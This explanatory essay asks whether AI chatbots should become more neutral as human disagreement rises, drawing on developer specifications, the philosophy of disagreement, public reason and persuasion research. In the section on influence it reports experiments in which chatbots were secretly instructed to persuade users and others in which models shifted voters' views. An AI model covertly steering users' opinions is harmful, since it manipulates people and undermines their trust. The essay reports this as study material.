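# Should AI answers become more neutral as measured human disagreement rises?

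## The rule and where AI developers already apply it

A disagreement rule is any policy that makes an AI's answers more neutral as measured human disagreement on the question rises. The AIs here are chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. They run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text by processing very large amounts of it. A chatbot that follows a disagreement rule will say plainly that the Earth is round, but if a user asks whether euthanasia should be legal, it will describe the main positions and leave the choice to the user.

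A neutral answer, in this sense, endorses none of the competing positions. A model can stay neutral by refusing to answer or by hedging, which means adding caveats, opposing points or expressions of uncertainty to a claim. It can also give a balanced answer, which sets out the case for two or more positions without choosing between them.

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week, in which about 5.75% of American conversations on Claude's consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Many of those involved nothing contentious, such as finding a government service, but the count also leaves out disputed questions about food or medicine that people wouldn't consider political. Only about 0.01% of conversations included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. More often people wanted information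 to help them decide for themselves, so a model's choice of what to include matters much more than its willingness to name a candidate.

### The four working parts

Applying a disagreement rule requires four choices. The first is a reference population, the group whose disagreement counts, such as a country's adults or the economists who study wages. The second is a measure, which turns that group's opinion distribution (the share of people who hold each possible answer) into a number. The third is a mapping from that number to the model's behaviour, using either a cut-off or a sliding scale. The fourth is the form of neutrality, since a refusal and a balanced answer are very different for the user. In symbols, if *p* is the opinion distribution and *D* the measure, the degree of neutrality is *f*(*D*(*p*)), where the mapping *f* never falls as *D* rises.

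A made-up case shows how much the answer to a single question depends on each choice. Suppose 60% of a country's adults answer yes and 40% answer no. The measure is the share of people outside the largest camp, here 40%, and the mapping calls for a balanced answer whenever that share exceeds 25%, so the model gives a balanced answer. If the measure instead covers only specialists, 95% of whom say yes, it drops to 5% and the model answers yes. If it still covers all adults but the cut-off rises to 45%, the model also answers yes, even though 40% of adults disagree.

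### Empirical questions, value questions and four test cases

The kind of question people disagree about also matters. Evidence could settle an empirical question, such as whether a food is safe, so disagreement may mean that the evidence is thin or that many people have not seen it. The answer to a value question depends on what people think matters or is right. People can agree on the facts and still answer it differently, so more evidence might not reduce their disagreement.

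Many questions mix factual issues with value judgments. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, includes a sample answer on whether to raise taxes on the wealthy. It covers revenue, investment and capital flight, which economists can study, and ends with fairness, which they cannot settle. A model that treats such a question as a single dispute will hedge even on the parts that have answers.

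Four questions will serve as test cases throughout.

| Question | Kind | State of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Is genetically modified food safe to eat? | Empirical | The public is divided; scientists largely agree that it is |
| Does a higher minimum wage cost jobs? | Empirical | Experts are divided |
| Should the death penalty be abolished? | Value | People who agree on the facts still disagree |
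| Should slavery be legal? | Value | Near-unanimous opposition now, open dispute in the past |

The public and experts disagree on the food question, so the rule's result depends on whose views are measured. On the minimum wage, experts disagree with each other, so a neutral answer looks reasonable even to someone who cares only about evidence. Whether to raise it is a separate question that depends partly on values. The death penalty also raises empirical questions, such as whether it deters murder, but many people would keep their view whatever the deterrence studies found. Slavery tests whether a rule tied to current opinion can be trusted over time, since a chatbot that tracked the views of American voters in 1850 would have given a balanced answer about it.

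### How a developer gets a model to comply

Developers start with a written specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or the document Anthropic calls a constitution, and then train the model to follow it. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses its constitution directly in training, both to produce synthetic training data and to rank responses. Roughly, the model learns from artificial examples of the behaviour the company wants and from rankings that show which answers it should have preferred.

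OpenAI treats its Model Spec as a target. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company usually aims for behaviour zero to three months ahead of what its models currently do, then trains and tests them against it. The models fall short because training lags behind revisions to the Spec, sometimes teaches the wrong lesson, and cannot cover every situation. A model that gave the right answers in training may also have learned them for the wrong reasons. A sentence in the Model Spec about neutrality is therefore evidence of what OpenAI wants, but only weak evidence of what ChatGPT does. Developers' own bias tests also provide evidence of how models behave.

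The last way to control neutrality is the system prompt, a block of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user usually doesn't see. Companies that build products on these models write their own instructions, which can turn neutrality off. In one example from OpenAI's Model Spec, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the approved reply is a plain no, followed by an argument. OpenAI concedes that this user may not know that the developer changed the default. It requires developers to make such changes explicitly, and it has promised never to use system messages to compromise objectivity on purpose in its own products, such as ChatGPT. Anthropic also lets businesses that build on Claude change its political defaults, within limits.

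### What OpenAI tells its models

In the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI sorts questions by kind before considering disagreement. It tells the model to answer factual questions using evidence from reliable sources and to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions such as euthanasia, the model should generally give context, including laws, social norms and differing cultural views, without taking a stance. OpenAI makes an exception for fundamental human rights violations. If a user asks whether genocide is justified or slavery should be legal, the model should state clearly that these are wrong.

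For topics with several perspectives, OpenAI says the model should give the strongest arguments for each significant view and "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". This is the closest OpenAI comes to a rule about disagreement. Both criteria support a balanced answer on the minimum wage, since neither experts nor evidence clearly favour one side. On genetically modified food, the evidence supports a plain answer, but allocating attention by public acceptance would give doubters a large share of the space. The instruction on factual questions suggests that evidence should take priority, though OpenAI gives no general method for weighing the two criteria against each other.

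The death penalty gets a neutral answer for a different reason. The model takes no stance on moral questions by default, so a shift in public opinion from an even split to 80–20 would not obviously change the answer. Slavery gets a firm answer because OpenAI specified one. That answer does not depend on public opinion, so it would have been the same in 1850. But someone has to decide which rights are fundamental, and that can be awkward. Many opponents of the death penalty think execution violates a fundamental right, and if OpenAI agreed, its exception for such rights would require the model to take their side.

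OpenAI also warns against "false neutrality", saying that the model should answer plainly and without excessive qualification where there is no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective. Journalists call this problem false balance, which means presenting positions as closer in support or evidence than they are. In one example, a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. The approved answer is yes, and OpenAI marks as a violation a reply that calls the question complex and refers to many perspectives. In another, a user asks for a one-word answer on whether it would be acceptable to misgender one person in order to stop a nuclear war. OpenAI again approves a yes, while acknowledging that some people might take offence. The model is therefore not obliged to be neutral just because some people object. The rule depends on whether an opposing view is valid, which cannot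 be determined by counting the people who hold it.

OpenAI mostly rules out refusal as a form of neutrality. It calls refusing to discuss a polarising topic "itself a form of agenda", arguing that silence favours the status quo, and tells its models never to avoid a subject only because it is sensitive or controversial. For example, a model asked about Tiananmen Square should describe the 1989 protests and massacre, and the Chinese censorship of both. Balance is also only the default, so a user who asks for a one-sided case, such as an argument for limiting buildings to three storeys, should generally get it.

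OpenAI has revised the Spec since then. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list new principles for teenage users in December 2025 and clearer handling of false premises in August 2026, but neither entry mentions neutrality. A larger rewrite followed on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the guidance had been reorganised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reported that the update also added defaults on supporting human agency and following relevant social norms. Because social norms differ from place to place, the second default could affect answers to disputed questions, depending on whose norms OpenAI considers relevant.

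In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions and judged them "philosophically and practically similar" overall. His main new complaint was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so neither the model nor the reader learns from them what to do in a hard case. The older example about tall people has the same weakness.

### What Anthropic tells Claude

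In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, Askell and Carlsmith ask for a model that people across the political spectrum would rightly see as fair. By default, Claude should lean towards balanced information on political questions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and keep unsolicited political opinions to itself, as most professionals who deal with the public do. It should also stay accurate on politically sensitive topics and make the best case for most viewpoints if asked.

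In the passage closest to a disagreement rule, Anthropic asks Claude to try to represent multiple perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus". The trigger is disagreement, whether about empirical questions or values. OpenAI's wording suggests a sliding scale, in which each view gets attention in proportion to its support. Anthropic's reads more like an on/off rule, although the surrounding text leaves Claude plenty of room for judgement.

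The switch gives a fairly clear result on three of the test questions. There is no consensus on the minimum wage or the death penalty, so Claude should present several views. There is a consensus on slavery, so this passage gives Claude no reason to present the other side. Genetically modified food is harder. "Empirical consensus" most naturally means agreement among people who have studied the evidence, and on that reading Claude should answer that the food is safe. A reader who took it to mean agreement among the public would expect several perspectives. Askell and Carlsmith also observe that what is appropriate on controversial subjects may vary by region and culture, which raises the question of whether a consensus in one country should govern answers in another.

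### The US government's purchasing rules

The US government has a related requirement for the language models it buys. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which set out two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Vought (2025), director of the White House budget office, passed them on to federal agencies in a memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, and the agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. According to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*, a model must acknowledge uncertainty where information is incomplete or contradictory, and its maker must not deliberately build in political judgements. Hedging therefore depends on how complete and consistent the information is, rather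 than on how much people disagree. Enforcement may be light. Hickok (2026) objects that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and puts little scrutiny on existing contracts.

### What the published rules leave open

Neither company specifies a reference population, a measure or a threshold, and neither does the federal guidance. OpenAI does not say whose "acceptance" counts, and Anthropic does not say whose "consensus" counts or how many dissenters would break it. Of the rule's four parts, the developers describe only the form of neutrality in any detail. A model has to fill in the rest from whatever impression of human opinion it picked up in training. The companies therefore apply something like the disagreement rule, based on estimated disagreement rather than the measurement the strict version requires.

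Some of this vagueness is deliberate. Askell and Carlsmith generally favour good judgement over strict rules, because rules fail to anticipate every situation and can do damage when a model follows them rigidly. OpenAI likewise gives its models lists of considerations for grey areas rather than one mechanical rule. This preference is reasonable, because no pollster has asked most of the questions that people type into a chatbot, and any fixed cut-off would treat two nearly identical disputes in opposite ways if they fell on either side of it.

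Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that judgement is harder to predict and to evaluate. That works against one of OpenAI's stated reasons for publishing the Model Spec, which is to help people tell whether a given behaviour is a bug or a feature. Suppose seven in ten economists came to agree that a higher minimum wage eliminates few jobs. One model might give that view as its answer and mention the dissenters in a sentence. Another might set out both cases, give the majority more room and endorse neither. OpenAI could defend either reply from its October 2025 text, and a critic could not show that it had picked the wrong one.

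## Reasons to treat disagreement as grounds for neutrality

A critic would need to know what neutrality is for before showing that one of those two replies was wrong. Its defenders offer three kinds of reason. First, disagreement may be evidence that a confident answer is mistaken. Second, a system that serves a whole society perhaps should not take sides in that society's disputes. Third, if a few models can change the opinions of hundreds of millions of people, their makers may want to avoid using that power. A developer could accept all three, but they support different kinds of answer.

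### Disagreement as evidence of error

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, imagines two equally reliable thermometers that read 68 and 72 degrees. Someone who owns one of them has no reason to trust it over the other just because it is hers. The argument from evidence extends this thought to opinions, and it needs three premises:

1. When people who are equally well informed and equally good at judging a question disagree about it, each has a reason to become less confident.
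2. The people whose disagreement the rule measures are equals of this kind.
3. A model with a reason to be less confident should give a more neutral answer.

Philosophers call people who are equally well placed to judge a question epistemic peers. In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, Christensen (2007) argues that peers who disagree should move towards each other's views. His main example is a restaurant bill. Five friends agree to add a 20% tip and split the total evenly. One works out in her head that each person owes $43, and another gets $45. The two have done this many times, and when their answers differed, each was right equally often. Neither is more tired tonight or has drunk more wine. Christensen concludes that each should treat the two answers as roughly equally likely.

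Suppose, for illustration, that each friend gets the sum right 95% of the time and their mistakes are independent. Before they compare answers, the first can be 95% confident in $43. Once she hears $45, she knows that at least one of them is wrong. The chance that only her friend is wrong is 0.95 × 0.05, or 4.75%. The chance that only she is wrong is the same, and the chance that both are wrong is 0.25%. These add up to 9.75%, so her confidence in $43 should fall to 4.75 ÷ 9.75, or about 49%.

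Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the equal weight view, the general principle that a person should give a peer's judgement the same weight as her own. He thinks that favouring her own would have absurd consequences. Suppose two friends judge a long series of horse races, and each time they disagree, one of them stays 70% confident that she is right. After enough races she would have to conclude, without ever having looked up a result, that her friend had made most of the mistakes and that she was the better judge.

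Kelly objects that the equal weight view leaves out the evidence that two people who disagree started with. Suppose the evidence supports 20% confidence in a hypothesis. One person is 20% confident, and the other, who has misread the evidence, is 80% confident. If they split the difference, both end up at 50%, and the person who was right has to move as far as the person who was wrong. Kelly also describes two people who both misread evidence that supports only 30% confidence. One arrives at 70% and the other at 90%. They settle on 80%, which is reasonable on the equal weight view even though both misread the evidence.

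Kelly's alternative is the total evidence view, on which a reasonable opinion depends on both the original evidence and the fact that other people have read it differently. The person at 20% should move up, because her peer's dissent suggests she may have made a mistake, but she need not go all the way to 50%. Kelly thinks this escapes Elga's argument about the races because it doesn't give people a general policy of favouring themselves. Only the person who read the evidence better gets to stay closer to her original view. Elga replies that she can't tell which of them did so just by comparing verdicts.

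Kelly and Elga agree that if the friend in the restaurant case says each person owes $450, more than the whole table's bill, nobody has to take the answer seriously. Kelly thinks the bill itself outweighs the friend's opinion. Elga, whose example uses $28 and $280, says the diner would have expected in advance to be right in any case where her friend's answer struck her as insane.

Another objection is that the same evidence can justify more than one opinion, so both peers may keep theirs. Christensen replies with an example of two doctors who have studied the same patient. One gives 65% credence to a theory that calls for an excruciatingly painful treatment, and the other gives it 35%. A doctor who admits that her colleague's figure is just as well supported can hardly use her own to justify the treatment. A separate puzzle, which Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical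 and Otherwise*, is that some philosophers reject the equal weight view, so anyone who accepts it seems bound to lose confidence in it.

The dispute between the equal weight and total evidence views matters here because the disagreement rule, *f*(*D*(*p*)), depends only on the distribution of opinion, *p*. On the equal weight view, that is roughly enough information, provided that *p* covers the right people. On the total evidence view, it is not enough, because two questions that split experts equally could deserve different answers if the evidence were strong on one and weak on the other. Kelly's total evidence view seems more plausible for a model that can read the studies as well as measure opinion among people who have read them.

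The second premise, that the rule measures disagreement among peers, is harder to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) lists what makes one person better placed than another to answer a question, including ability, evidence, background knowledge, time spent and bias. A national poll about genetically modified food mixes people who differ on all of these, which illustrates the difficulty described in the title of King's 2012 paper, *Disagreement: What's the Problem? or A Good Peer Is Hard to Find*.

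Elga uses the scarcity of peers to defend the equal weight view against the charge that it would make everyone agnostic about everything. He describes Ann and Beth, friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about abortion and also about whether people have souls, when doctors may withhold treatment from dying infants, and what part rights play in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she does not expect Beth to be as reliable on abortion as she is herself, and the equal weight view does not require her to suspend judgement. Elga says Ann should still hear Beth's arguments with an open mind rather than listen only to her own side, and should change her view a good deal when someone who shares more of her outlook disagrees with her.

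The argument from evidence is stronger for a chatbot than for Ann. Ann can discount Beth's view of abortion on the grounds that Beth is wrong about souls, but a chatbot can't, because its developer has asked it to be fair to people across the political spectrum. But this restriction also leaves the chatbot with little basis for deciding who is a reliable judge of a moral question.

The third premise confuses being less confident with being neutral. A forecaster whose confidence in rain falls from 90% to 70% after talking to colleagues should still say that she expects rain. She can accurately say "it could go either way" only when her confidence gets close to 50%. The argument from evidence therefore supports hedging in proportion to the uncertainty. It supports a fully neutral answer only where the evidence and informed opinion, taken together, are close to evenly balanced.

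### Why the number of dissenters can mislead

Elga accepts that if 99 independent peers have considered a question, a person's own view should count for only a hundredth of the total. He appeals to a result associated with the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet. As a group grows, its majority becomes almost certain to be right, provided that the members judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong.

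In the restaurant example, a third friend, also right 95% of the time, might say $45, making the count two to one. If she did the sum herself, the probability that $45 is correct rises from about 49% to roughly 95% or more, because two people would have had to make the same mistake for it to be wrong. If she copied the second friend's answer without checking it, the count is still two to one, but the probability stays at 49%.

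Barnett's *Belief Dependence* gives an extreme case of this. One person judges the sex of chickens by their head movements, and millions of people judge it by their strut. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies either. When a chicken walks by, the one person says it is female and the millions say it is male. An onlooker who knows all this should consider the two answers equally likely, since exactly one of two equally reliable methods has failed. A poll would show almost no disagreement, even though the onlooker should be as uncertain as possible.

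Most real opinions fall somewhere between wholly independent and copied. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) gives a formula for these cases. If every pair of *N* equally good experts has the same correlation ρ, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical, the group carries as much information as *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent experts. At a correlation of 0.2, ten experts are equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones, a hundred to 4.8, and a thousand to just under 5. No matter how many experts join, the group never exceeds the equivalent of 1/ρ independent experts, which is 5 in this example. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, likewise found that the upper bounds "tend to be remarkably low".

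Correlation between advisers also makes their agreement less reassuring. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If they were independent, all 14 would be wrong on about one question in 20 million. That rises to about one in 2,000 when the simulation's underlying variables have a correlation of 0.2, and to about one in 66 when the correlation is 0.5.

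Kelly concludes that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". He uses an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that nearly all philosophers of his generation who trained at Oxford accepted a certain distinction in the theory of meaning, while most who trained at Harvard rejected it. Presumably they did not all reach their views independently. Jennifer Lackey, Barnett's opponent, points out that copying can have some value, because someone who checks whether a source is reliable before trusting it has contributed that check. This is fair, but such a check adds much less than a fresh investigation would.

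An opinion poll counts each respondent once, whatever the source of the opinion. If a tenth of a country's adults came to doubt the safety of a food after watching the same documentary, measured doubt would rise by ten percentage points, but the documentary would be the only new evidence, if it contained any. Scientific consensus should likewise count for less when many experts rely on the same few studies. So a rule meant to track evidence would have to account for where opinions came from, which the distribution of opinions does not show.

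### Legitimacy and public reason

According to the argument from legitimacy, a chatbot can have good reason to stay neutral even when the answer is not in doubt. Similarly, a civil servant may be certain which party would govern better and still have good reason not to tell the people who come to her office.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known account of why such restraint might be owed. He observed that people who reason carefully and in good faith still reach different conclusions about morality and politics, and he called the causes the burdens of judgement. The evidence on hard questions is complex and conflicting. People who agree about which considerations matter may weigh them differently. Concepts such as liberty and harm are vague at the edges, and people's life experiences affect how they apply them. Often there are serious values on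 both sides and no agreed way to rank them. Rawls expected such disagreement to last in any free society because it can arise without anyone being stupid or selfish.

Rawls thought citizens should settle basic questions of justice through public reason because they hold political power over one another. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, summarises public reason as "arguments and evidence that any citizen could reasonably accept". For instance, a legislator shouldn't defend a marriage law by citing scripture alone, since many of the people who must obey the law don't accept scripture's authority.

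Extending this reasoning to chatbots requires assuming that reasonable people will go on disagreeing about many of the questions users ask, that a system much of society relies on should not side with some of these people against others, and that declining to endorse a position is a way of not taking sides. Each assumption has an obvious objection.

Some disputes last because people are prejudiced, have money at stake or have never seen the evidence, rather than because of the burdens of judgement. A poll that records a 60–40 split does not distinguish these disputes from reasonable ones. Rawls's defenders can accept this, since he never claimed that all disagreement is reasonable, but a developer then needs criteria for deciding which disagreements justify neutrality.

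It is also doubtful that the duty falls on a company. Rawls applied public reason to judges, legislators, candidates and citizens voting on fundamental matters, and he exempted universities, churches and other associations. A chatbot can't tax or imprison anyone, and users can switch to another. The usual reply is that AI's scale makes the duty apply anyway. OpenAI itself expects AI to become "a foundational technology for society", comparable to basic internet infrastructure. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) claim, more modestly, that it is an essential public good to have some models that people on all sides use and trust, though they see nothing wrong with AI built for advocacy. That would put the duty on general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT but let a campaign run a partisan bot.

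Even then, public reason restricts only the reasons people give, not their conclusions. A judge who follows it still has to decide the case. A chatbot could follow it and still argue for abolishing the death penalty from premises that most citizens share, such as the risk of executing an innocent person. An argument for neutrality needs the further premise that a chatbot, unlike a court, doesn't have to reach a verdict and can leave it to the people who will live with the result. That premise is reasonable, but it goes beyond anything in Rawls.

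### Does staying neutral favour the status quo?

The objection to the last step is that declining to take a side helps whichever side is already winning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with the example of a doctor who can't tell whether surgery or medication would be better for a patient. She can suspend judgement about which is better, but while she keeps deliberating, the patient does not get surgery. Similarly, a country with the death penalty continues to execute people while its citizens read that there are good arguments on both sides. OpenAI accepts a version of this objection and gives it as the reason for telling models not to refuse polarising topics.

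Defenders of neutrality can reply that a chatbot's answer leaves the decision to the user, who can still vote, campaign or change her mind. A good balanced answer also presents the strongest case for reform to people who may never have heard it, which could help a small movement more than the side everyone already knows. The objection is therefore strongest against refusals and vague hedging. It is weaker against balanced answers but still has some force, because a reader who remains undecided may leave things as they are.

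Neutrality is hardest to defend in disputes where one side is deeply unjust. Another American philosopher, Michael Sandel, raised this problem against Rawls by recalling the debates of 1858, in which Stephen Douglas wanted the national government to stay neutral on whether slavery was wrong, and Abraham Lincoln argued that it could not. Rawls answered that any reasonable political view must respect equal basic liberties, which rule out slavery, so Douglas's position was not reasonable. This answers the objection, but it relies on a moral judgement about which positions are reasonable, and whoever writes a chatbot's rules has to make that judgement too.

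### Influence and trust

The last argument is that it would be bad for a few companies to steer public opinion on disputed questions, even unintentionally. A few models talk to a very large number of people and can change their views. Neutral answers would limit this influence and help people on both sides trust the system.

Most tests of whether models can change people's views have instructed the model to persuade. The largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), reports three survey experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statement again. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, the strongest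 standard model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved people by almost 12 points. GPT-4.5 moved them by 10.5 points and xAI's Grok 3 by 9.

Conversation worked 41% better than a 200-word persuasive message for one model and 52% better for another. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. The most effective strategy was instructing models to supply facts and evidence, which made them 27% more persuasive than telling them to be persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

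These models are now more than a year old. The newer *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI also had sizable effects on political behaviour, such as signing petitions. In all these experiments, however, users had agreed to discuss a political issue, and the model had been instructed to persuade them.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied AI persuasion in ordinary use. They built a chatbot with the usual features, recruited registered voters from three US states, and let them use it for four weeks. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for the next eight weeks. The first group used an unmodified chatbot. The second used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income,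 a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The third used the unmodified chatbot and had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

| Treatment | Shift in attitudes (standard deviations) | Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly income |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

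The one-point shift was too small to distinguish from zero. The main reason seems to be that the chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the hidden-persuasion group had seen it mention the subject at all. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to the app, and the figure still reached only 60%. This fits Anthropic's finding that politics comes up in a small share of conversations. The result is reassuring about a company that wants to slip its views into chats about unrelated subjects such as recipes. It is less reassuring about a user who asks a chatbot directly whether her country should introduce a basic income, because she has raised the subject herself.

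A smaller experiment in the same study comes closest to testing what a neutral default would change. In the third week, before the main treatment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they instructed to give some participants a favourable view and the rest a balanced account of the pros and cons. Participants who got the favourable version were then 0.168 standard deviations more positive about social media than the rest, and three weeks later the gap was still 0.101. So on a topic that users do raise, a slanted answer makes a modest but lasting difference to their views compared with a balanced one.

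None of this shows that models persuade people without being told to. The most relevant evidence is an experiment from early 2024 by Yujin Potter and colleagues, which Stray describes. Several models discussed politics with American voters, under instructions to include their "own subjective thoughts" but not to persuade. Voters of every political orientation became more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points. A model that gives opinions can therefore change people's views even when told not to persuade them. But those models are several generations old, and they were told to give opinions, which Claude and ChatGPT by default don't do on political questions. Whether an ordinary answer from a current model shifts views remains largely untested, but a shift of even one percentage point would amount to a million people in every hundred million.

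Even if models do have this influence, it might not be bad. Stray argues that if one side has better facts and arguments, it should persuade people, and that a news service that could never change anyone's mind would be dysfunctional. He considers a model trained to have no effect on how people vote. Whenever a user was about to change her mind for a good reason, the model would do best in training by hiding the information or arguing against it, which would protect existing opinions, including wrong ones.

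This seems right, and it means that a neutrality rule should not aim at zero influence. But the worry remains, because an answer can be persuasive without being a good argument, as the fall in accuracy found by Hackenburg and colleagues shows. Concentration adds to the problem. The mistakes of a thousand newspapers and teachers, each making the best case they can, partly cancel out, but one model making the case to everyone spreads the same mistakes to everyone, so their opinions are no longer independent. A later poll might then find near-unanimity on some question, but that agreement would be only about as strong as evidence as one model's judgement.

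Neutral answers don't guarantee less influence either. The developer still decides which facts and arguments go into them, and in the British experiments much of the persuasion came from facts. The claim about trust has better support. Stray and colleagues asked 7,434 Americans to rate answers on 20 divisive policy issues, and found that answers with a short paragraph for each side won similar approval from both, with an average gap under 5 percentage points. That gives companies, and perhaps citizens, a reason to like balanced answers. But people can approve of a wrong answer, and the study can't show how often that happens. Stray and colleagues wanted a definition of neutrality that could work despite lasting differences in values, so they chose policy questions, such as whether to support carbon taxes, rather than factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing.

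### Three aims and four test questions

Under the argument from evidence, a model should lower its confidence to the level that the evidence and informed opinion support. Under the argument from legitimacy, it should not endorse any reasonable position, however confident it is. Under the argument from influence and trust, it should give an answer that people on both sides find acceptable. Developers tend to pursue all three aims and call each of them "neutral", but the results conflict on some of the test questions.

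| Question | Accurate confidence | No endorsement | Acceptable to both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is genetically modified food safe to eat? | A confident yes | Yes, since the science is not in serious dispute | A yes that takes doubters' concerns seriously, or a balanced answer |
| Does a higher minimum wage cost jobs? | An estimate with wide uncertainty | No reason to withhold the estimate, but no view on raising the wage | Both cases, in terms that each side accepts |
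| Should the death penalty be abolished? | Unclear on the value question, hedged on deterrence | No endorsement | Both cases, in terms that each side accepts |
| Should slavery be legal? | A confident no | A firm no | No today, a balanced answer in 1850 |

Public doubt about the safety of genetically modified food is only weak evidence against the scientists' view, because most doubters are not the scientists' peers and many rely on the same sources as one another. The argument from legitimacy also lets the model say the food is safe, since Rawls allowed uncontroversial findings of science into public reason, while taking no side on whether shops should have to label it. The argument from trust is harder to apply, because someone who has avoided such food for years may find a flat yes insulting. If her approval is the goal, the model has a reason to make the science sound less settled than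 it is.

The minimum wage is the best case for the argument from evidence, since the people who disagree have studied the question and know each other's work. Even here, disagreement does not justify declining to answer. A model that followed Kelly would read the studies, take into account that the answer may depend on the size of the increase, and give a range. It might also lean one way. An answer that only described two camps would please both but give the user less information than the evidence allows.

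The argument from evidence gives limited support for neutrality on the death penalty. It applies to disputes in which there is a fact to get wrong, and philosophers disagree about whether moral questions are like that. Even if they are, Elga's treatment of Ann and Beth suggests that no neutral test would show whose moral judgement to trust. The case for neutrality here rests mainly on legitimacy and trust, and it would be about as strong if opinion were split 70–30 as 50–50, so long as the minority's position was reasonable. A sliding-scale rule would treat those two splits differently, and neither legitimacy nor trust gives a reason to do so.

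Slavery shows most clearly how these aims differ. A model in 1850 designed to win approval from both sides among American voters would have set out the slaveholders' case with care. One that followed the argument from legitimacy would have refused, on the ground that no reasonable view denies some people basic liberty. The argument from evidence would also have given little reason for neutrality, because slavery's defenders had often learned their views from the same parents, preachers and newspapers, many of them profited from it, and enslaved people were not counted among the voters.

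## Whose disagreement counts

Anyone counting disagreement first has to decide whom to include. The electorate of 1850, for example, excluded enslaved people. On some questions, the choice of whom to include can by itself reverse a model's answer.

### Scientists and the public

In 2014 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, put the same questions to scientists and to the general public. It surveyed the scientists, 3,748 US members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), online and a public sample of 2,002 adults by telephone. The results appear in *Public and Scientists Express Strikingly Different Views about Science-Related Issues* (2015).

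| View | Scientists who hold it | Adults who hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Genetically modified food is safe to eat | 88% | 37% |
| Food grown with pesticides is safe to eat | 68% | 28% |
| Human activity causes most climate change | 87% | 50% |
| Humans have evolved over time | 98% | 65% |
| Scientists should use animals in research | 89% | 47% |

Genetically modified food produced the widest gap between scientists and the public of the 13 topics in the surveys, at 51 percentage points. Pew Research Center's *Attitudes and Beliefs on Science and Technology Topics* (2015), a companion chapter, reports that 57% of adults thought the food was generally unsafe. The earlier made-up case measured disagreement as the share of people outside the largest camp, with a cut-off of 25%. That share is 12% among the scientists, so the model's answer would be that the food is safe, but it is 43% among the public,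 so the answer would set out both sides.

The pesticide question shows a different problem. About 69% of adults said that food grown with pesticides was unsafe, while 68% of scientists said it was safe. Because the share outside the majority is almost the same in both groups, 31% and 32%, a disagreement rule would make the model about equally neutral whichever group its developer polled. But if the model took the majority's side whenever less than 35% of the group fell outside it, it would call the food unsafe if the developer had polled adults and safe if the developer had polled scientists.

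Counting the public's views can therefore make a settled question look open, or even make the wrong answer look settled. If doubts about genetically modified food spread from 57% of adults to 80%, measured disagreement would fall to 20%. A model that followed the majority would then tell people, without hedging, that the food was dangerous.

Some of the public's disagreement also comes from mistaken beliefs about scientists. Two-thirds of adults told Pew Research Center that scientists did not clearly understand the health effects of genetically modified crops. *Americans Don't Trust Scientists' Take On Food Issues*, from the public broadcaster WILL, describes another survey, in which just over half of respondents believed that about half of scientists or fewer considered genetically modified food safe. A balanced answer would tend to confirm that belief, and if the answer influenced the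 next poll, the rule would help produce the disagreement it measures.

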